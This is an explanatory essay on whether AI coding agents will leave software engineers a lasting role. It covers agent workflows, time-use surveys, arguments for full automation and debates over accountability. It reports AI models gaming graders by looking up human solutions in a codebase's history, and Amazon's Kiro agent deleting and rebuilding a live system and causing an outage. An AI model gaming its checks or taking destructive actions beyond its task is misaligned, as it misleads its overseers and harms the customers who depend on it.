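# Will AI-driven software development leave human engineers with no lasting role?

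## What software engineers do and what AI agents now do

Software engineers make programs that other people can rely on. They decide what a program should do, then design, write, check, release and maintain it. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work themselves. They now give a growing part of it to coding agents, AI systems that work on a software task by editing files and running programs and tests over many steps, without a person guiding each one.

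The shift has gone furthest at the companies that build AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude writes roughly 90% of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Estimates elsewhere are lower. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked 1,149 people who write code or manage developers about 2025, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed, EconoTimes reports. That figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because "assisted" can cover a great deal.

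Whether this leaves human engineers a lasting role depends on what their job involves besides writing code. One small change to a program can illustrate most of that other work.

### One change, from request to repair

Suppose an online shop wants customers who return a sale item to get store credit instead of money. Somebody has to turn that one-sentence request into a specification, a description precise enough to build the software from and check it against. The specification has to cover orders that mix sale and full-price items, orders paid partly with a gift card, and orders placed the day before the rule began. Online buyers in the European Union can usually cancel within 14 days and get their money back, so the rule cannot apply to them during that time.

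Before agents, an engineer or a product manager (the person responsible for what a product does) found such cases by talking to the owner, the accountants and perhaps a lawyer. Agents now do part of this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers describe using agents to draft and validate requirements documents. An agent can read the existing refund code and list the awkward cases in minutes. It cannot tell from the code which answer the shop wants, and if nobody supplies one, it will usually pick something plausible and carry on. Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes about coding agents, argues in *The Factory Model* (2026) that agents fill gaps in a specification with assumptions, and that the assumptions compound.

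Next, the engineer designs the change, choosing where to put the rule (in the refund code itself, or in a table that shop staff can edit without an engineer) and how to notify the accounting system that a return produced a credit and no payment. Agents can propose and compare designs, and people still mostly choose among them, though that may change. In *What Remains of Software Engineering* (2026), Chris Paxton, who writes mainly about robotics, expects that AI will increasingly drive the design documents too.

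Agents have changed the writing of code more than any other step. Stripe's *Minions* describes how this works at the payments company. An engineer tags an app in the chat thread where colleagues are discussing a change. An agent then starts on an isolated machine, with no access to the internet or to live payment systems, and reads the whole thread and the documents linked from it. It writes the code, and ordinary scripts force it through fixed steps such as style checks. Stripe then runs a selection of its more than three million tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. If some fail, the agent gets one more attempt. It then prepares a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that needs approval before anyone merges it. The engineer who started the run reads the result and either asks a colleague to review it, sends the agent back with further instructions,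 or finishes the work by hand. When Stripe first published the account, it was merging over a thousand such pull requests a week, none of them containing human-written code, and it soon raised the figure to more than 1,300.

The refund rule also needs new tests, which check that a returned sale item yields credit and a returned full-price item yields money. Engineers used to write these along with the code, and agents now write both. But if an agent misreads the rule and gives credit for everything, a test based on the same misreading will pass. Osmani therefore recommends writing the tests first, watching them fail, and only then letting the agent write code to pass them.

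The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads and approves the change. Until recently, humans did this almost everywhere. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it, and companies have responded by letting agents review code as well. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a set of review agents called Claude Ship, which Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* as an attempt to shorten the queue of waiting pull requests. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks, AI review and human approval that depends on how risky a change is, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

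Meta goes further for low-risk changes. Its RADAR system merges them automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, and PyTorch, the open-source AI library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers (InfoQ, *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*, 2026). The practice has spread beyond the AI companies. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). Most companies would probably still want a person to approve a refund rule, because it moves money.

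After approval, the team releases the new version of the software to its users, often to a small share of them first. Scripts have handled the routine steps for years. Engineers chose when to release, watched the logs, and decided whether to continue or roll back. Agents can now do much of the monitoring.

Finally, engineers fix what breaks. Three weeks later, a customer returns half of an order and mistakenly receives both the credit and a refund. An engineer on call would once have spent an evening tracing the cause. Today an agent can often trace it and propose the fix. Stripe finds its agents particularly useful for engineers on call, who start several at once to clear many small problems. Someone at the shop must still decide whether to ask the customer for the money back.

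### Programming is a part of the job

Programming, in the sense of turning a settled specification into working code, is only the middle part of software engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that US labour statistics have counted programmers and software engineers separately for more than two decades. Programmers earn much less, and the number of programming jobs has been declining.

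The study usually cited on how software engineers spend their time is *Today was a Good Day* (2019), for which Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft. The developers reported spending 17% of a typical day on coding, 15% on meetings, 14% on fixing bugs, 10% on email, 8% on testing, 5% on code review and 3% on specification. In earlier research summarised in the study, the share of time spent on coding ranged from 9% to 61%, mostly because researchers counted different activities as coding and asked different people.

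These are developers' own estimates from a single company, but they hold up reasonably well elsewhere. In *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021) asked 192 engineers working from home in spring 2020, at more than 190 organisations, about the same fifteen activities. Coding took up 18% of their time, and the activities ranked in much the same order, though with fewer meetings.

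If agents made coding instantaneous and nothing else changed, a developer who spends 17% of the day coding would get roughly 1.2 times as much done (1 divided by 0.83). Including bug fixing and testing, where agents are also strong, raises the share to 39% and the output to about 1.6 times. The lowest and highest shares in the earlier studies, 9% and 61%, would raise output to about 1.1 and 2.6 times.

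The assumption that nothing else changed is weak, because some of the other hours went to work that was needed only when coding was slow. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter requests before anyone wrote code because engineering time was expensive, and that they no longer do. On the other hand, the 3% for specification surely understates how much deciding people do, since they settle much of it in meetings and email. Meyer and colleagues found that developers resent meetings while they are building but consider them constructive during planning, specification and release.

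Newer surveys have not settled how agents are changing engineers' workdays. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that they spent about 11% of their time coding and 12% on communication and meetings, but it used a different list of activities, and only 8% of the people invited responded. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of developers who use AI tools, found that writing code took 29% of their week. These numbers don't establish a trend. Anthropic's account of its own staff is more suggestive. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that employees have taken up "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents.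 The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

Osmani divides AI coding tools into three generations. The first predicted the next line as a programmer typed, and didn't change how programmers worked. The second wrote code from a task described in ordinary language, while the programmer corrected it at every step. Current agents take a specification and work on it alone for half an hour, several hours or sometimes days. They install what they need, write tests, fix failures and submit a pull request. The change was quick. In 2025 only about a quarter of professional developers used agents even weekly, according to a survey cited in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025).

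How much work developers give agents varies, though. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers at large companies usually gave agents small, well-defined tasks on production software, each taking a minute or less, and kept runs of about 20 minutes for prototypes. By contrast, InfoQ reports that one pull request on Anthropic's Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

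How closely people supervise an agent matters as much as how long it runs. In vibe coding, the user tells an agent what to make, does not read the code (and may not be able to), and accepts the result unless something is visibly broken. In supervised agent work, which many engineers call agentic engineering, a person who understands the system directs the agent, checks its output and is responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as two ends of a spectrum and argue that people who conflate them overestimate how replaceable engineers are. They cite a dataset of agent sessions from open-source developers, in which vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes made by humans alone. The developers volunteered their logs, so the figure may not hold for others. The stakes are also higher for Stripe, whose code runs to hundreds of millions of lines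 and moves more than a trillion dollars a year, than for a weekend prototype with no customers.

More software work now falls in the middle of the spectrum. Paxton thinks it is increasingly a waste of time for a human to look over every line, and would have agents review the detail while a person reads their report and checks that the change was worth making. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team, which is made up of professionals, keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. A team like that supervises its agents, but no longer in the way the refund example suggests.

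### Four senses of a lasting role

People who argue about the future of engineers are often discussing different things. A lasting role here means paid work making software that people would still do after agents can perform every task now in the job, or that agents never end up doing. That idea involves four separate questions.

One question is whether people will go on writing code by hand. For most professional work the answer is already close to no, though that doesn't mean engineers will lose their jobs. Some engineers mourn the change. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, Gergely Orosz, formerly an engineer at Uber and Microsoft, describes the sense that something valuable that took years to acquire is suddenly being taken away. Many developers also liked coding. The Microsoft respondents spent about 30 minutes more reading and writing code on good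 days than on bad ones, according to a summary by DX, a company that studies developer productivity.

Good software needs engineers if they improve the results, for example if a shop would get a better refund system with an engineer directing the AI agents than with the owner directing them alone. Engineers could make that difference for a bank but not for a bakery.

Whether companies will employ many engineers depends on demand. Even if engineers remain indispensable, companies may need only a few if one person with a hundred agents can do what a department did. But companies could still employ many if cheap software leads people to want far more of it.

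Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Liability is accountability that a court can enforce, usually by ordering payment. Law or custom could require a named person to be accountable for the refund system even if no human improved it, but that person could be the shop's owner rather than an engineer.

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering one of these questions and drawing conclusions about another. Four views have emerged. Some people expect agents to take over the whole job, including deciding and checking, and leave engineers no lasting role. Others expect agents to do all the work while people still have to approve it and answer for it. Narayanan and Kapoor are among those who think that deciding what to build, and delivering something a team can vouch for, will stay human however good agents become. A fourth group expects cheaper software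 to increase demand and create kinds of work that do not exist yet.

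## The view that software engineering will be fully automated

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) observe in *How to fully automate software engineering* that by May 2025 AI models outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks, but coding agents still needed close supervision. The agents were unreliable, lost track during long tasks and coped badly with work unlike their training tasks. The paper attributes these faults to training data. If it is right, better data will remove the faults, and eventually no part of software engineering will need a person.

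They have a stake in the diagnosis because their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise software engineering and sells them to the leading AI labs. Its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work.

### Too little practice

Erdil and his co-authors concede that models learn far less efficiently than people do and make up for it with more data. The internet supplied enough text to teach models language, but not enough to make them competent at a job. Erdil and his co-authors compare the situation in 2025 to trying to train GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, when no amount of computing power would have made up for the shortage.

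They propose to fill the gap in two stages. A model first trains on examples of professionals doing the work. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The examples have to come first because a model that fails every time gets no useful signal from the scores.

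Reinforcement learning has tended to produce models that do well on the tasks they practised and poorly on others. The argument for full automation depends most on the claim that training on more varied tasks will fix this, just as training on enough varied text gave language models abilities that nobody had taught them one by one. In 2025, this claim rested mainly on the analogy with language.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, calculate that one person would need about six years to solve the 600,000 maths problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They estimate that labs would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work before reinforcement learning used as much computing power as the earlier training on text.

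In this account, engineers lose their work to AI in stages. As agents take over the coding, engineers spend more time planning features, deciding what an application should cover, testing and coordinating with other teams. When agents can do those things as well, many engineers could move into engineering management, product management or running software companies, until AI can do those jobs too.

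### A practice task and its grader

AI developers call the simulated workplace an environment. It consists of the actions a model can take, such as editing files and running programs, and everything those actions affect. A task adds a prompt that states the goal and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a common type of task in which the environment is a copy of a codebase with a known bug and the grader runs tests to check whether the model fixed it.

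The online shop's refund rule would work the same way. The environment would be a copy of the shop's code from just before the change, and the prompt would be the finished specification. The grader would run tests that return a sale item, a full-price item, a mixed order and an EU order inside the 14-day period, and check what each customer got back.

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a task and three pass. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in those three attempts more likely. If all 64 fail or all pass, there is no difference in results to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want an initial pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

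Most of the difficulty is in making the grader reliable. Models find ways to score well without doing the work, such as looking up the human solution in the codebase's later history. Builders have to find and close these loopholes, which takes many rounds.

### Vague wishes and maintainable code

Tests work for the refund rule only because somebody has already decided what the rule is. The shop's owner is more likely to say "make returns less of a headache", and no test can check that. Erdil and his co-authors themselves say that a central difficulty is scoring an agent on how well it serves customers who don't have a full specification in mind.

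According to Mechanize's account of its engineers' work, tests check a model's output reliably, but they require the task builder to write such a precise prompt that the model no longer practises working out what the customer wants. A second language model that grades the output against written criteria is more flexible, but it may give the same output different scores. The company combines the two methods.

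Maintainability means how easily engineers can understand and change code later. It is hard to grade because the harm from bad design appears long after the code is scored. For example, an agent might record a shop's store credits as negative payments and pass every refund test. Two years later, when the shop starts selling in a second currency, it might have to rewrite half of its accounting code. Erdil and his co-authors use the term "trapdoor decisions" for choices like this, which are easy to make and hard to reverse. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, but some make better design trade-offs.

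Mechanize has found ways to grade parts of this. It favours tasks in which a model fails because it settled an ambiguity without asking the people concerned and made a choice they would have rejected. It also favours tasks in which a model fails to follow a codebase's existing conventions. Both failures concern judgement, and a grader can detect them as long as the task's author knows the right question or convention in advance.

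Another approach is to train models on work where the answer already exists. In replication training, as Barnett and colleagues call it, a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. A grader then compares the two. This rewards care and persistence over a long project, and there are many suitable programs. But it involves no customer, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that it will lead to full automation.

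### Can agents learn what nobody can grade?

Erdil and his co-authors argue that agents won't be limited to the parts of engineering that a grader can score, because graded practice only has to take models part of the way. In their view, once models have learned how to learn, companies can put them to work, and the models will improve from their own successes and failures as people do. A new engineer at the shop has no grader either, and finds out that she misunderstood the refund rule when the accountant complains.

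In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that AI models' skills already carry over substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but almost none about coding, where he expected models to do the whole job within one or two years.

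Patel objected that models cannot learn on the job. His video editors come to understand his taste over months, but a model that picks clips from a transcript fairly well does not improve however often he uses it. Amodei replied that coding is different because an agent can read all at once a codebase that a new employee would take six months to absorb. This answers only part of the objection, because code often does not show what the owner wanted or which alternatives the team rejected.

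Anthropic has some evidence that agents are improving at loosely specified work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic employees' most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. This measure reflects whether the engineer was satisfied that day, so it doesn't show whether the code was easy to change a year later.

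Learning from deployment would help most where real work gives quick feedback, such as when a reviewer rejects a change, a release fails or a customer complains. It would help least with decisions like the negative payments, because two years of other changes would make it hard to tell which choice caused the trouble. Human engineers face the same problem and still acquire judgement from a handful of bad experiences and from colleagues' stories. Agents could in principle learn from the histories of thousands of codebases, if the owners allowed it. The grading problem therefore seems more likely to delay full automation than to prevent it, though how long the delay might last is uncertain.

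### Among the first jobs to go, and among the last

Erdil and his co-authors would call software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. AI that writes all the code would not meet this standard, nor would AI that does everything engineers do today, because engineers can move to whatever work agents still do badly. AI would have to be able to do nearly everything a person can do at a computer.

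They call such a system a "drop-in remote worker". A company would bring it in like a remote employee, and it would handle whatever the job turned out to involve, without anyone having to break the work into tasks for it. At the online shop, it would notice that the refund rule confused customers, raise this with the owner, agree a new rule, consult the lawyer, change the software, and answer the accountant's questions the following month.

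The paper therefore argues that, paradoxically, software engineering is one of the first white-collar jobs in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, but may be one of the last that AI takes over completely, probably after a large share of other office work. It compares the near future with the history of compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, which took over much of the work of programming without ending the profession.

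For somebody choosing a career, the number of engineers employed along the way may matter more than the date of full automation. The authors expect most jobs to survive the first stage, but they do not estimate how many will remain in the later ones. By their standard, software engineering would not be fully automated if a company that once employed 500 engineers still needed two.

### What Mechanize's own engineers do

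At Mechanize, a small test case with about 35 staff by its own count, the first stage has gone roughly as the essay predicted. Its engineers now write little code, because "humans writing code is too slow". They spend most of their time telling agents what to build, having them write tests, and using them to analyse how other agents performed on a task. One engineer takes each task from idea to finished grader, typically in a week, and spends the longest checking that the grader is fair and robust.

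The company also warns recruits that they will probably underestimate agents. It advises them to take their first idea for a task and make it ten times harder.

Work of this kind exists only because agents still fail at something. Each task has to expose a real weakness in the best current models, and training on enough such tasks should remove both the weakness and the need for the task. Mechanize already automates parts of task creation, but it expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers where one is enough now. Mechanize's job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, attributes the need for this work to models' continuing failures at the "judgment-heavy parts" of engineering. If the founders' argument is correct, the engineers they hire are making their own expertise unnecessary, and the founders say openly that they need those engineers until then.

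### Agents in place of software

Mechanize assumes that agents will keep producing software. Zhenfeng Cao, who works at an investment company in Shenzhen, argues in *Agentic Software* (2026) that in many cases agents will make software unnecessary. In an ordinary program, engineers write all the rules before the program runs. In what Cao calls an agentic system, a language model with tools and a memory works out what to do when a request arrives, writes code if it needs any, and then discards it.

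The online shop would then have no permanent refund software. When a customer returned something, an agent would read the shop's policy and the order, write a few lines of code to calculate the credit, issue the credit and delete the code. The owner would state the policy and check the outcomes, and nobody would maintain a refund module.

Cao argues that software complexity makes this shift inevitable. A program with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts, and each pair may or may not interact, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of interaction. Ten parts allow about 35 trillion patterns. In Cao's view, people's ability to reason about such systems stays fixed, while models' ability grows with computing power.

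The count is correct, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Models face the same explosion, which would exceed any plausible growth in computing power just as it exceeds what people can handle. Engineers cope by dividing programs so that most parts cannot affect each other, and Cao accepts that real systems come nowhere near the upper limit. At most, the argument shows that models may manage larger systems than people can. Fixed code also has advantages over an improvising agent. It treats identical returns the same way, and the shop doesn't pay for a model every time the code runs.

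Cao later softened the claim. The version of 4 June 2026 was titled *The End of Software Engineering*. A week later the paper was called *Agentic Software*, and Cao wrote that the discipline was growing into something larger, in which practitioners would state goals, coordinate agents and audit results. In his roadmap, people still set goals and ethical limits in the last stage, which he expects to begin in 2028.

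He also cites evidence against a quick transition. EvoClaw, a benchmark published in 2026, tests agents on a series of changes to the same program, so their earlier mistakes carry over. The models of the time scored more than 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% on EvoClaw. The design also partly addresses the grading problem, because an agent that writes code that is hard to change will lose marks on the next change.

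If agents are replacing software products, businesses should be buying fewer of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports mixed evidence of this. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money those purchases involved, and purchased software's share of US investment still rose over the period the paper's data cover. Most of the organisations that skipped a purchase presumably now own ordinary programs that somebody has to maintain, which isn't quite what Cao describes.

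### Company leaders' forecasts and their record

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected people to become more productive while they still did those tasks, but thought AI would eventually take them over too, in every industry.

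Six months later, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated, from industry surveys, that AI wrote only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Amodei maintained that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote an average of about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase in October 2025. The share came close to 90% only if single-use scripts and similar code were also counted.

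By Anthropic's own figures, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave the company's figure as 90%. If that figure counts merged code, the forecast came true at Anthropic about a year late. It has not yet come true across the industry, where even Google had reached only 75% by April.

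The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human work remains. Redwood Research pointed out that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, and guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. That guess may have been too low. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, although the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

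Amodei made a bolder forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying that models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. He prefaced this with "I don't know" (Rahul M, 2026, *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*). It looks very unlikely that models will do all of this work by January 2027, when the twelve months end. Anthropic reported in its 2026 essay that large gaps remained between Claude and people in choosing goals, for engineering as well as research. In September, the company said that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

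Talking to Patel in February, Amodei complained that people had misread his forecasts and set out the stages he had in mind. AI first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Engineers then find higher-level work. He thinks demand for engineers will later fall by 90%, but he gave no date.

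In late 2025, by contrast, he had said that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code usually needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. The two statements are compatible if they describe different stages. Anthropic appears to be between the first stage and the third. It is still hiring engineers, but Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts make up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before, and that its hiring managers now value judgement and autonomy more and technical expertise less.

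## The view that people will remain only to answer for the result

Suppose agents reach Amodei's last stage and do every task in an engineer's job. Then the online shop's refund software pays several thousand customers twice. The agent that wrote the software has no money, job or reputation to lose, so suing, firing or shaming it would achieve nothing. The accountant and the shop's owner will still want to know what happened and who will fix it. Many engineers conclude that people will keep a place in software only because someone has to answer for the work, even if no human does any of it.

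The idea is much older than coding agents. According to an old IBM slide that still circulates online, "A computer can never be held accountable", so it must never make a management decision.

The argument doesn't depend on people being better than agents at anything. An engineer who designs, programs and tests worse than an agent still has a livelihood she could lose, and the agent doesn't. Progress in AI therefore does little to refute the argument. Its weak point is the step from "somebody must answer for the result" to "engineers will have paid jobs answering for it".

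### Engineers who want to own the result

Some engineers welcome this role because they think answering for software was always the core of the job. Matteo Collina chairs the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. In Adventures in Nodeland's *The Human in the Loop* (2026), he describes handing most new issues to AI, including security vulnerabilities, and then reviewing every change himself. For a security fix, he checks whether the change really closes off the attack and whether the AI missed an unusual case. His work before was similar, since open-source maintainers spend much of their time judging code from strangers. He regrets that he has sometimes released contributions he did not fully understand.

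Collina also explains why customers might pay for this. He was replying to Mike Arnaldi, a developer who had built a market-analysis tool in two hours without reading its code. Arnaldi wondered what software development still was if he could copy a product costing $30,000 a month. Collina answers that customers of the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service, pay for the people behind it, who understand markets and regulation. If a bug in the copy leads someone to make a bad trade, it isn't clear who would take responsibility.

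Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, divides the work between agents and engineers differently. Agents run an inner loop of investigating a task, writing the code, checking it and repeating. Engineers own an outer loop, in which they set the constraints, examine the agents' evidence, and decide whether to ship the work, block it or send it back. Whoever makes that decision must be able to explain later why the change seemed safe. Osmani suggests that codebases carry a written record of what people understood when they accepted a change, what evidence they relied on, and who was accountable. He thinks a technical advantage now lasts about one release, while responsibility for work an engineer has signed off on lasts a career.

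Collina reads everything that ships, whereas Osmani expects agents to ship more than anyone can read and has people decide how much to sample. That difference matters a great deal for the number of jobs. Some companies follow a rule like Collina's. *From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration* (2026) examines a project in which an engineer had to sign off every line of AI-generated code, on the grounds that AI cannot assume liability. One engineer there used to spend about nine hours coding for every half hour of planning, and said the ratio had since reversed.

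Armin Ronacher, who created Flask, a popular toolkit for building websites, accepts the premise with less enthusiasm. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) writes that machines without sentience can never carry responsibility, and that people will find ways to take it because society will demand it. But he can also picture a company where agents receive customers' complaints directly, write fixes and review each other's work, and a person rubber-stamps the results in the morning.

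### Blame without control

A person who only rubber-stamps AI's work contributes little except a name. Joe Greathead, who has worked as a developer at the e-commerce company Shopify, makes this complaint in Blog Too Far's *Scapegoat in the loop* by comparing AI with a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules and can correct it. If a linter's correction breaks something, colleagues blame the linter and report the bug to its makers, but if AI-generated code breaks something, they ask the developer why he didn't catch it. Greathead concludes that companies keep a human in the loop because they want to sell an unreliable product without taking the blame for it.

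The comparison is a little unfair, because a linter behaves the same way every time and people can reasonably trust it, while AI models are known to make mistakes. Still, the developer becomes responsible for the tool's errors without gaining any control over how often it makes them. Kyle Kingsbury, an engineer known for testing databases, expects some companies to employ people as "meat shields" for the AI systems they supervise, though perhaps not under that title. Kingsbury adds, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that companies may find it convenient to have subcontractors to blame when the system as a whole misbehaves.

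The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern before coding agents existed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest operator.

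One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme, then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus already knew about the icing and had started to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American headlines focused on the pilots. US aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it the software controls.

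Elish's more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who may have been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish describes a failure that did not produce a scapegoat. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. A reviewer of AI-written code is easier to blame than those technicians were, because the faulty line was on the screen and anyone looking back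 can say the reviewer should have noticed it.

Something similar happened at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service. It deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see the engineer as a crumple zone, blamed for a sequence of actions that nobody could have interrupted. They are right about the outage itself but less convincing about what came before. Somebody had decided what the agent could access, and Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule to agents. The engineer may not have been responsible for either arrangement.

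Medsker and Virmani argue that genuine oversight requires knowing why the agent proposes an action, having time to think about it, and having a power to refuse it that the system enforces. They write that most companies provide "a checkbox". *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) considers a case in which a reviewer approves a confident but misleading AI-written security report and attackers then get in, making liability hard to assign. It proposes reserving the final decision to merge for people and keeping permanent logs that link each AI judgement to whoever authorised it. Such logs would show who approved a decision, but they would also make it easier to blame a reviewer who had no time to check the report.

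### When nobody answers

People will have a job answering for software only if organisations want somebody to answer for it, and often they would rather nobody did. The British writer Dan Davies coined "accountability sink" for an arrangement that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that no one person is answerable for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes the definition from his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A sink "has to break a link", so that feedback from the people affected never reaches the system that made the decision.

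In one of Davies's examples, an airline employee at the gate tells a passenger that someone else has her seat. The employee can't change the decision, company policy forbids calling anyone who can, and the passenger leaves angry at nobody in particular. In another, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol Airport in 1999 without import papers, and staff put them into an industrial shredder on the orders of the Dutch agriculture department. The airline, KLM, later said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but made an "assessment mistake". Davies remarks that the only safeguard was a vague hope that staff would disobey if an order looked grotesque enough, and that nobody can realistically follow instructions 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. Companies that employ people to approve agents' work rely on much the same hope.

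He also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this standard, a reviewer who cannot reject a change without missing the week's target is accountable in name only. Reviewers may also not understand what they approve.

A company has to employ someone to take the blame as a crumple zone, but it needs no one for a sink. The online shop could leave disputed refunds to an agent that applies the policy and can't make exceptions, and customers' complaints would go no further than the agent. The shop might lose some of those customers to competitors with better service, but airlines have survived for decades with powerless gate staff.

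Davies writes in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, while others arise when organisations make decisions on an industrial scale, because people can't relate to a system as they would to a person. Martin Sustrik, a former Google engineer, argues in his essay *Accountability sinks* that less blame can be safer. Google's engineers write outage reports without blaming anyone, so that colleagues will be honest about what went wrong. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway, and 35 people died. She told her supervisors about her mistake and wasn't punished, which left investigators free to look at the faulty equipment and the workload that had made the mistake likely.

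### Correcting a machine instead of punishing a person

If the purpose of accountability is to prevent the next failure, machines may be better suited to it than people. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that people who call computers unaccountable mean that nobody can punish a computer socially. He sees punishment as only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one. A company can watch a computer constantly, take it out of service, alter how it works and replace it, and doing any of this to an employee would be monstrous. When one of Waymo's driverless taxis ran over a cat in San Francisco, the company's name was on the car and the news spread widely. Masley guesses that human drivers would have hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, often without anyone learning who did it.

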